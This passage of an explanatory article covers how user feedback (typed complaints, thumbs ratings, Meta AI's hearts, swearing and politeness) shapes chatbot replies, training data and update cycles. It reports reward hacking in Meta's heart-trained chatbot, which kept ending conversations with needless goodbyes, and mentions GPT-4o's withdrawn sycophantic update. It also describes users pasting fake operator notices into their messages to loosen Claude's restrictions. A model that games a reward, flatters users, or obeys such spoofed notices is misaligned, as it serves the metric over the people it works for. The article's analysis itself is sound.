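| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
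| The same, but written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the answers written using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before the training. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants. Training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow such instructions less closely.

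A simpler method, which trains the model towards replies that users praised and away from those they complained about, also had mixed results. It improved Mistral on MT-Bench but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data. The researchers found examples of users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests, so training on praise can reinforce the wrong behavior.

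### Putting a score into the context

A typed complaint can explain what went wrong, whereas a thumbs-down is closer to a bare number. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can use such numbers if they are in its context. They call this in-context reinforcement learning because the model improves from rewards while its weights stay the same.

One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, in rounds that worked as follows:

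1. GPT-4.1 writes a solution step by step.
2. In a separate request, GPT-4.1 scores each step from 0 to 3, depending on how likely the remaining numbers are to reach 24.
3. The program adds the attempt to the context for the next round, with the word "Reward" before each score.
4. The program alternates between asking for a solution unlike any earlier one and asking for the best solution based on the attempts that scored highest.

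With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the puzzles at least once in 50 attempts. When it made 50 independent attempts without a record of earlier ones, much like a user pressing regenerate 49 times, it solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out any correct solution.

As with regenerated replies, the average success rate is misleading here. A single attempt succeeded on 6% of puzzles. If every puzzle had had a 6% chance on each attempt, 50 attempts would have solved

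1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

of them. The actual figure was 49%, so about half the puzzles must have been much harder than the average suggests. Most of these became solvable when the context contained the earlier attempts and their scores.

The model used the scores as well as the record of earlier attempts, which alone could have helped it avoid repeating itself. When Song and colleagues left out the scores and asked for a different solution each time, performance was significantly worse. It also fell when they kept only the last three attempts in the context, so a longer record helped.

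In this task the scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, so they added no outside information. A model can still benefit from its own scores if it is better at judging a solution than at finding one. In another test, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Each attempt received a score for how much of the real abstract's wording it contained, which gave the model information it couldn't have had otherwise. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, but the model kept improving over 200 rounds when it saw its scores.

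The researchers also measured the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, an open model, during a writing task. Attention heads control how much the model draws on each part of the earlier text. Of 2,048 heads, 29% attended significantly more or less to replies with high scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is a correlation, but it fits the other evidence that the scores influence what the model writes.

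Scores weren't always better than other forms of feedback. The researchers compared them with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticizes its own answer in words and then revises it. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 47% with scores and 43% with Self-Refine. When the model could reason at length before answering, it solved 80% with scores and 83% with Self-Refine. Neither method involved a user, who might explain what they want better than the model can guess it.

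These results suggest that a product could make ratings affect the next reply by adding them to the context, but they don't show that one thumbs-down would help much. The models in the experiments received many scores for attempts at the same task, along with instructions for using the scores. A user typically rates a few replies to different questions, and a thumbs-down doesn't indicate which part of a reply was bad. If the user in the February example clicks thumbs-down on the answer 29, the model might infer that 28 is right, because there are few alternatives. After a thumbs-down on a 600-word essay, it would have much less information about what to change.

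### Swearing, politeness and promised tips

A complaint's tone enters the context along with its content. In November 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots are less likely to fix a problem when the user swears. *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) presented this as a sign that rudeness could be making the answers worse.

Searchable, an analytics company, analyzed 8 million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026 and had agreed to share. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the company's finding that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year.

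According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the study, the chatbots had fixed the problem by the end of the conversation in 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm, clear corrections. They left it unfixed in 35% and 24%, respectively. The Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) instead gives success rates of 24% with insults and 35% without. These are probably the shares of unfixed problems, mislabeled and swapped, since the Ukrainian report quotes the full set of figures directly.

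The study compares different people with different problems, so it can't show that swearing caused the worse results. People may swear mainly after several failed attempts, when the problem is already hard for the chatbot. 葉 reports that 52% of hostile messages followed failures such as ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers and misunderstandings.

This could explain the whole difference. Suppose chatbots fix 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 70% of calm corrections concern easy problems, the chatbots will fix

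0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%

of them. If only 37% of complaints with swearing concern easy problems, the result is about 31%. These are the two rates in the study, although tone has no effect in this example.

The two groups may also differ in how much information they give the model. The comparison group consisted of clear corrections, while someone who only swears hasn't explained what to fix. According to NEWStalk 870's summary, Searchable advises users to tell the chatbot exactly what went wrong and skip any preamble, polite or rude. That advice makes sense even if swearing itself does no harm.

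An experiment can separate tone from content by changing one sentence of a prompt and leaving the rest alone. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) did this with promised tips, after a social media post claimed that they improve replies. The researchers ended each prompt with an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response, or with a statement that there would be no tip. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. With the randomness setting at zero, the models favored the most probable token each time, which makes it much easier to attribute a changed answer to the added line.

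A promised tip or a threat differs from feedback because it comes before there is a reply to judge. But like the tone of a complaint, it is part of the context and can affect the model even though it contains no information about the task.

Experiments with politeness have had mixed results. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Penn State researchers found the rudest prompts seemed to get the most accurate answers. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and that the effect on a given question was hard to predict. These results are about the wording of requests. The tone of a complaint might have a different effect, because the context also includes the failed reply that prompted it.

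Some reactions to tone follow from the operator's instructions. In its April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude not to curse unless the user asked it to or cursed a lot, so constant swearing can change the wording of a reply. Anthropic wanted the substance to stay steady. Claude should admit mistakes and work on fixing them without apologizing excessively, and it shouldn't become more submissive if the user turned abusive.

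On November 12, 2026, Anthropic began prohibiting "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its models. NEWStalk 870 describes such behavior as grounds for banning a user, so persistent abuse can now affect more than the next reply.

### Notices from operators and errors from tools

An operator can also add its own judgment to the conversation. For example, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder when a message triggers a classifier. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, which creates a security problem because users can type text there that looks like a notice from Anthropic. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic told Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions or ask it to act against its values, so Claude should be cautious about any supposed notice in a user's message that does either. Claude should follow the long-conversation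 reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

Text in a conversation normally stays in the context for later replies, but in August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test feature that lets developers limit a system message to the current turn. The message remains in the stored history, but Claude stops receiving it once the user sends another message. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to send reminders without letting them pile up. A developer could use it to include a note about a thumbs-down in the context for one reply only.

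Tool errors, such as the message a coding agent receives when a test fails, have an advantage over most user feedback because they often identify the fault and come from a program that checks the result the same way each time.

Song and colleagues tested something similar in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where a model runs experiments by typing commands. After each command, the model sees the result, and it earns points for completing parts of the task. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of the model used in the Game of 24, repeated 30 of these tasks with its earlier actions, their results and its points in the context. After enough rounds, it scored about 20% higher than with the other methods, even though two of them also had access to the points. The environment's feedback was always correct, but human ratings can be mistaken, as can software tests that contain errors.

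### What carries over to the same user's later chats

Feedback can outlast a conversation if the product saves it for that user. The clearest documented case involving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is ChatGPT Pulse. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) presented it as a preview for Pro subscribers. ChatGPT researched topics that might interest the user each night and showed the results as a set of cards in the morning.

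OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on cards among the signals the feature used to choose topics. The others were memory, typed requests, news and any connected apps, such as a calendar. A thumbs-down on a card about tennis might therefore have led to fewer cards about tennis. Users could also review and delete their feedback. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model received the ratings as text or whether other software used them to rank topics.

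OpenAI claimed that this guidance would make Pulse "more personal and useful" over time, but its launch post includes no measurements of the effect. The post does report that many college students who tried Pulse early started to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This suggests that requests helped, but the effect of thumbs ratings remains unclear. An outsider could have tested the ratings by setting up pairs of accounts with the same chats, giving the same topics opposite ratings in each pair, and comparing the cards on later days.

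Pulse ratings apparently affected only the person who gave them. An OpenAI representative named Kaplan said that a user's feedback would improve only their own Pulse the next day, according to techyes' *Openai really really wants you to start your day with chatgpt pulse*, a repost of a news article. Conversations that began in Pulse could have a wider effect, because OpenAI could use Pulse interactions in a user's chat history to improve ChatGPT if the user had left "Improve the model for everyone" on. The help page doesn't specify whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as an interaction.

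OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse, and it recommends scheduled tasks instead, which can produce a daily briefing from the user's interests and past chats. In its instructions for the switch, OpenAI tells users to ask for what they want in words and doesn't mention ratings.

Memory can carry typed feedback, such as a request for metric units, over to later conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe a list of everything Claude remembers, in which the user can edit or delete any item. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for organizations, and it leaves out sensitive topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them.

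A saved note can also preserve a mistake. If a user wrongly insists that 1900 was a leap year and the product saves this as a fact, the note could affect answers in other chats. The user can find and delete the note, but can't do the same with something a model learned in training.

These release notes describe what memory does but don't include how much it improves replies. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues is some evidence that stored notes can help, but an ordinary user's notes are more varied than that agent's and may be out of date.

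These effects are tied to an account, so one person can have several profiles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 30, 2026 announce that users can switch between two accounts in the mobile apps, each with its own chats, memory and settings. A preference saved in a work account won't apply in a private one.

Tone settings change replies more directly. When OpenAI announced a new model in *GPT‑5.1* (November 2025), it offered eight styles, including professional, candid, quirky and cynical. It also began testing separate controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji use.

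Since the same release, GPT-5.1, a new style or custom instruction has applied immediately to all chats, including open ones. Previously, it applied only to chats the user started after setting it. A user who finds the assistant too chatty can therefore change the setting mid-conversation and get a different tone in the next reply.

OpenAI doesn't describe the mechanism, but the product could replace the old style instruction with the new one when it assembles the context for the next reply, while keeping the conversation. The earlier replies remain in the old tone, and the model may continue to imitate them to some extent. OpenAI says GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions more reliably than its predecessor, but gives no figures.

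### OpenAI's promise of real-time feedback

After withdrawing a GPT‑4o update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April 2025. In it, the company promised to let users choose from several default personalities and give real-time feedback that would directly affect their own chats.

The personalities arrived later that year, and GPT-5.1 expanded the selection. It is less clear what became of the real-time feedback, because OpenAI doesn't present any feature in its later announcements as fulfilling that promise. The closest match also came with GPT-5.1. If ChatGPT detects during a conversation that the user wants a certain tone or style, it can offer to update their settings. Someone who keeps asking for shorter answers can accept the offer, and the new setting then applies to all their chats.

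This feedback directly influences a user's interactions, but it works through what the user types. Pulse did use the rating buttons, but OpenAI designed it to deliver new cards once a day, so a rating could affect only a later day's cards. Neither announcement describes a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that changes the next reply in an ordinary chat.

OpenAI could let users turn a rating into a saved setting. For example, when a user gives a reply a thumbs-down for being too long, ChatGPT could show an option to make future replies shorter. The user would then know what the feedback had changed and could reverse it.

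## How does a click become training data?

A rating gives the company a label for a reply. In some products it also lets the company train on a conversation that the user's settings would otherwise exclude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe these permissions on their help pages but publish much less about what they do with the data afterwards. Researchers at Meta have described the whole process for one chatbot.

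### What a rating sends

ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts. Turning it off stops OpenAI from training on new conversations, with a few exceptions. For example, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

Suppose this user spends an hour discussing a medical diagnosis, then asks for a soup recipe in the same chat and gives the recipe a thumbs-up. The permission covers the diagnosis as well as the recipe. If the user had asked for the recipe in a new chat, the permission would have covered only the recipe.

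OpenAI doesn't disclose how many of these conversations it uses. It gives thumbs up and thumbs down only as examples of feedback, so it is unclear whether regenerating a reply counts. If a user hasn't opted out, OpenAI may train on the conversation whether or not they rate a reply, and a rating only adds the user's judgment.

When someone with a personal Claude plan rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, though details in the text could still identify the person. The stored conversation excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied it into the chat. Anthropic asks users separately whether it may train on their chats, but doesn't say whether a rating overrides a "no". The safer assumption is that it does, because the terms for feedback allow training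 and don't mention the setting.

Under Google's terms, feedback can include more than the rated conversation. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, Google doesn't train on their chats unless they send feedback. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, that feedback includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps that appear in them. Google's reviewers see this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. With the setting on, Google may already train on the user's chats, and deleting them doesn't remove copies that human reviewers have seen.

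### Business accounts and Claude Code

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic may train on a chat if an employee rates a reply in it. The employer can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons, as Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains. Administrators of developer accounts have a similar switch, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*.

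OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that organizations share no data for training unless they explicitly opt in. In the Playground, where developers try out OpenAI's models, the thumbs-down button appears only after an account owner turns on feedback sharing. Users who click it can choose to send the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

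Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a rating prompt with very different terms. It sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, answering sends only the rating, not the conversation or code. Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session. If the user agrees, it uploads the transcript and a log file after removing recognizable passwords for online services, but leaves source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps these files for up to six months and says it does not train on them.

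The `/feedback` command in the same program sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. In August 2025, Anthropic kept feedback transcripts from Claude Code for only 30 days and promised not to train generative models on them. The current page has no such promise for `/feedback`, so someone who learned the old rules could easily misjudge what they are agreeing to.

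### From a conversation to a training example

A company can't use a stored conversation as a training example straight away. It normally has to do four things:

1. It selects conversations and removes personal details. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but its help page doesn't explain how.
2. It attaches a label. This can be the user's rating or a reviewer's judgment. Google's reviewers also write better replies, which Google uses to improve its models' future answers.
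3. It trains a reward model to predict the labels.
4. It trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The details of the third step depend on whether users compared two replies or rated one.

### Learning from a comparison

Suppose a user sees two answers to the question of how many days February had in 1900, and prefers 28 to 29. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn two scores into the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

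P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a higher score for A gives more. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the user's choice of A, is

loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B).

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make this number smaller on average.

At first, the reward model might score the wrong answer, 29, at 1 and the right answer, 28, at 0. The predicted probability that the user prefers 28 is then σ(0 − 1) ≈ 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

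The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. The scores, like the user's choice, therefore don't show whether either answer is good.

### Learning from single thumbs

Most ratings concern one reply. In this case, a developer can train the reward model as a classifier, with σ(r) as the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The loss is

- −ln σ(r) after a thumbs-up;
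- −ln(1 − σ(r)) after a thumbs-down.

If the user sees only the answer 29, a score of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% probability of a thumbs-up. When the user clicks thumbs-down, the loss is again 1.31, and lowering the score to −1 would reduce it to 0.31. The click provides evidence that 29 was a bad answer, but not that 28 would have been a good one.

Separate ratings also make it harder to tell what the user was judging. People may give more thumbs-ups in friendly chats than in arguments about tax, whatever the assistant writes. A classifier trained on these ratings can then reduce its loss by recognizing friendly chats, which doesn't help it choose between two replies in the same chat. In a comparison, both replies follow the same conversation, so its tone can't explain why the user preferred one.

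Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured how much the lack of pairs matters. They took a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies, randomly removed one reply from each pair, and labeled the other 1 if it had been chosen and 0 if it had not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the chosen reply in new pairs than a reward model trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap shrank with more data.

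This is encouraging for companies that have millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few comparisons. The experiment shows that a classifier can work without pairs, but it doesn't show how well one would handle the errors in real ratings, because the people who produced these labels had read both replies and someone who clicks a thumb has usually read only one.

### Training without a reward model

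KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on replies labeled good or bad. It doesn't need pairs. For each labeled reply, it compares the assistant with a frozen copy of the version it started from:

r = ln(probability of the reply now / probability at the start).

If training has halved the probability of the answer 29, then r = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The loss is

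- w_good × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a good reply;
- w_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for a bad reply.

Here z estimates how far the assistant has moved, on average, from its starting point, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls as good replies become more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to z. The two weights help when one kind of label is much rarer than the other.

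The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, z is the reference point. Since σ is nearly flat for very high and very low inputs, a reply far from z has little influence on training. This can limit the damage from a mistaken label, but the assistant may learn little from a correct label on a difficult example.

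### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues used reactions from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. The researchers call hearts implicit feedback, although users give them deliberately. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one.

They chose hearts partly because these had the strongest positive link with whether new users stayed. If a user gave hearts to a share of their first-day replies from the chatbot that was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of being active on days 8 to 14 were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that better replies made them stay, because people who already liked the product may have given more hearts.

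The training set contained 1 million examples, 100,000 of them with a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many. Each example consisted of:

- up to ten turns of the earlier conversation;
- the user's latest message;
- the chatbot's reply;
- a label of 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 if it didn't.

A label of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the user disliked the reply. Most people never react, even to answers they find useful.

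The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights as a classifier on this data. About 85% of the time, it would score a later reply that received a heart higher than one that didn't. It had little preference for long replies but was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also tended to score justified refusals low, because users rarely gave them hearts. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate reward model to protect safety.

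### Forecasting what users would do

Han and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They collected replies from ten versions to the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. They compared these averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested the versions on live users.

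The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Meta can therefore use the classifier to screen out versions that users would probably like less, before any user sees them. The researchers recommend combining it with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since it mainly measures a positive tone.

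None of the ten versions had been trained directly to get hearts. Training a chatbot against a predictor is a harder test of the predictor, because the chatbot may learn to give replies that score well without pleasing users.

### Training the chatbot to get hearts

The chatbot in the main experiment was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights that already followed instructions. Three reward models scored its replies:

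- The helpfulness model had learned from annotators' choices between pairs of replies, with the Bradley-Terry loss.
- The safety model had learned from pairs that expert annotators had checked for safety violations.
- The heart model was the classifier trained on users' reactions.

Each model had its own set of prompts. The safety model, for example, scored replies to requests designed to provoke harmful answers. This let the researchers train for all three goals without using the heart model to score replies to dangerous requests.

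For each prompt, Meta's chatbot wrote four replies, and the training method used the highest-scoring one to update the weights, so the chatbot learned to write replies that score well. Chai also had a reward model choose the best of four replies, but only to decide which one to show, so its chatbot never changed. The reward models' scores would be less reliable if Meta's chatbot moved too far from its original behavior, so a penalty kept it close. Training took about 10,000 updates and one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

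The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three, with at least 1 million messages per version.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
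| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, but hearts remained rare. A 28% increase means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The predicted chances are much higher than the real ones because the researchers deliberately included so many hearts in the training data. But relative to the version with weight 0, the predictions rose by 18% and 33%, roughly in line with what users did.

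The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. Chance could therefore explain the 9.7% increase, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 28% increase.

Helpfulness also fell somewhat. Han and colleagues report a 16% drop in the average score at the highest heart weight, but this percentage has no clear meaning, because adding a constant to all Bradley-Terry scores would change it. The difference of 0.25 is more informative. If these are raw Bradley-Terry scores, annotators would prefer the version with weight 0 in about 56% of typical comparisons (σ(0.25) ≈ 0.56). Safety violations also rose slightly. The paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety is therefore too generous, at least for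 the version that gained the most hearts.

### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

After the training, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The study doesn't show that people got better answers to factual questions, and training with the heart model was very unlikely to improve those answers.

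The version with the highest heart weight also started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot said goodbye and wished them well. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the chatbot learned to score well without doing what hearts were supposed to measure.

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average reply, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. But the users were probably already leaving and gave the heart because they were happy with the conversation as a whole, not because the chatbot said goodbye.

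Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the version with weight 0. Reducing the heart weight made the problem less visible but didn't remove it. At the lower weight, the researchers didn't see repetitive farewells, but "bye" was already almost three times as common.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the reply a high score. This would stop a large gain in predicted hearts from making up for an unhelpful reply, which can happen when the two scores are combined in a weighted sum. They didn't test this idea, and it would work only if the helpfulness model gave low scores to replies with unnecessary goodbyes.

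The live test measured hearts, not whether people came back in later weeks. The researchers chose hearts partly for their link with retention, but a link that holds when people react spontaneously may disappear once the chatbot has been trained to elicit those reactions through its tone. OpenAI had a more public failure with user ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### Ratings as a test result

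A company can learn from ratings without training on them. In an A/B test, it randomly gives some users a new version of the assistant and others the old one, then compares their feedback. If the new version gets more thumbs-downs, the company can cancel the release. A click then helps determine which version everyone gets.

Such tests need many messages when the signal is rare. At Meta, users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages. At that rate, even a test with 1 million messages per version has a margin of error of about 9% of the baseline rate. With 10,000 messages per version, each version would get about 10 hearts, so a 28% improvement would mean about three more hearts, which could easily happen by chance.

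Companies can also use the data to train other models used alongside the assistant. Google uses feedback to help Gemini detect unsafe requests and avoid unsafe replies. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has not clicked a button or allowed training.

### The router in GPT-5

User feedback can also help decide which model answers a question. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

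Suppose users often got a quick answer to a tax question and then switched to the reasoning model. The router could learn to send tax questions to the reasoning model from the start. Other users would then get different answers, even though neither answering model had changed.

OpenAI has since removed most of this automatic switching. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported in December 2025 that free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan would have to select reasoning models themselves. The router, which OpenAI had been training on user feedback, had increased the share of free users who used these models from under 1% to 7%. User feedback also contributed to the change, as OpenAI said it showed that these users preferred the standard chat experience.

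Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching for longer, and in June 2026 they could still turn it on or off. By October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT no longer switched to a higher thinking level for their complex requests, though it could still switch for safety reasons. OpenAI removed that sentence from the page later that month but still told these subscribers to choose the level themselves.

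In ChatGPT Business, the fast "Instant" option can still add reasoning automatically, and users can control this with the "Higher intelligence" setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. For large companies and universities, only workspaces with special medical routing can move to a higher thinking level automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Older models may also redirect requests for safety or personal finance features.

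OpenAI doesn't say whether it still trains any of these systems on model switches or ratings. The router described in 2025 is therefore good evidence that a company has used such signals to choose between models, but not that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT affects this choice today. Google says it may use Gemini users' data, including their feedback, to learn how to route requests to the most suitable model, but it doesn't say how much weight a rating has.

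## How soon can feedback change the model itself?

A company can choose how soon it uses feedback to update a model's weights. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart, while Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated one of its models every couple of hours. With updates that frequent, the weights can change during a conversation. But the new weights reflect feedback from many users, so one person's click wouldn't visibly improve the next reply they get.

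### Why large assistants change in separate releases

According to Willison (2025), ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025, a year after its launch. That is about one every ten weeks.

Waiting lets a company train on a large batch of feedback. A single thumbs-down may be a mistake or a matter of taste, but random errors largely cancel out over a million ratings. The company also needs time for tests, because new weights can change answers unrelated to the feedback. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends rechecking earlier fixes after each update, since further training can weaken a model's safety behavior.

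Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that frequent updates are a problem mainly because they invalidate earlier checks on the model, not because they take computing time. Those checks include benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, and they apply only to the exact file that was checked. Their method stores new knowledge in a separate file that an operator can subtract to restore the original exactly. They acknowledge that the old test results still don't apply while the addition is in use.

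Updating a model in separate releases also makes it clear which version to withdraw. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025 and began rolling it back on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

*RADE* (2026) suggests making fast changes by storing user preferences and recent facts in memory outside the model, and slow changes through less frequent weight updates. These updates come with regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work.

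### BlenderBot 3, an early public attempt

In August 2022, Meta released a chatbot on the web to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that "continually learns" in its full title, but explains in a footnote that training would happen in large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

A thumbs-down did affect the next reply, however. After the user picked a reason, the chatbot sent a prewritten apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could easily have mistaken this for learning, although the model's weights stayed the same.

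The successor, BlenderBot 3x, came out in June 2023. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained it on data from August 5 to November 17, 2022 (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023), so the earliest feedback took about ten months to reach a published model. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

The researchers used some of those months to have crowdworkers check samples of the messages and ratings. They also looked for ways to filter out misleading feedback, because about 30% of participants had provoked the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. A system that updates every few hours would have to filter feedback automatically.

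### Cursor's Tab model: updates every two hours

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, the model handled over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trained the model on users' reactions.

In their simplified example, the model should show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

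0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will otherwise show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

The training method lets the model act partly at random, then makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. It requires "on-policy" data, meaning reactions to the version that Cursor is about to update. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

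The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Whatever the original rate, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model apparently improved mostly by learning when not to make a suggestion. For example, if users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

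Reactions can also influence suggestions without any retraining. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot used a small separate model to decide whether to show a suggestion. One of the model's 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so pressing Tab to accept one could affect whether the next one appeared.

Cursor's post doesn't define exactly what counts as a rejection. In an open-source version of the method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule would therefore train the model to withhold good suggestions that users take longer than 10 seconds to read.

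### Composer: a new version every five hours

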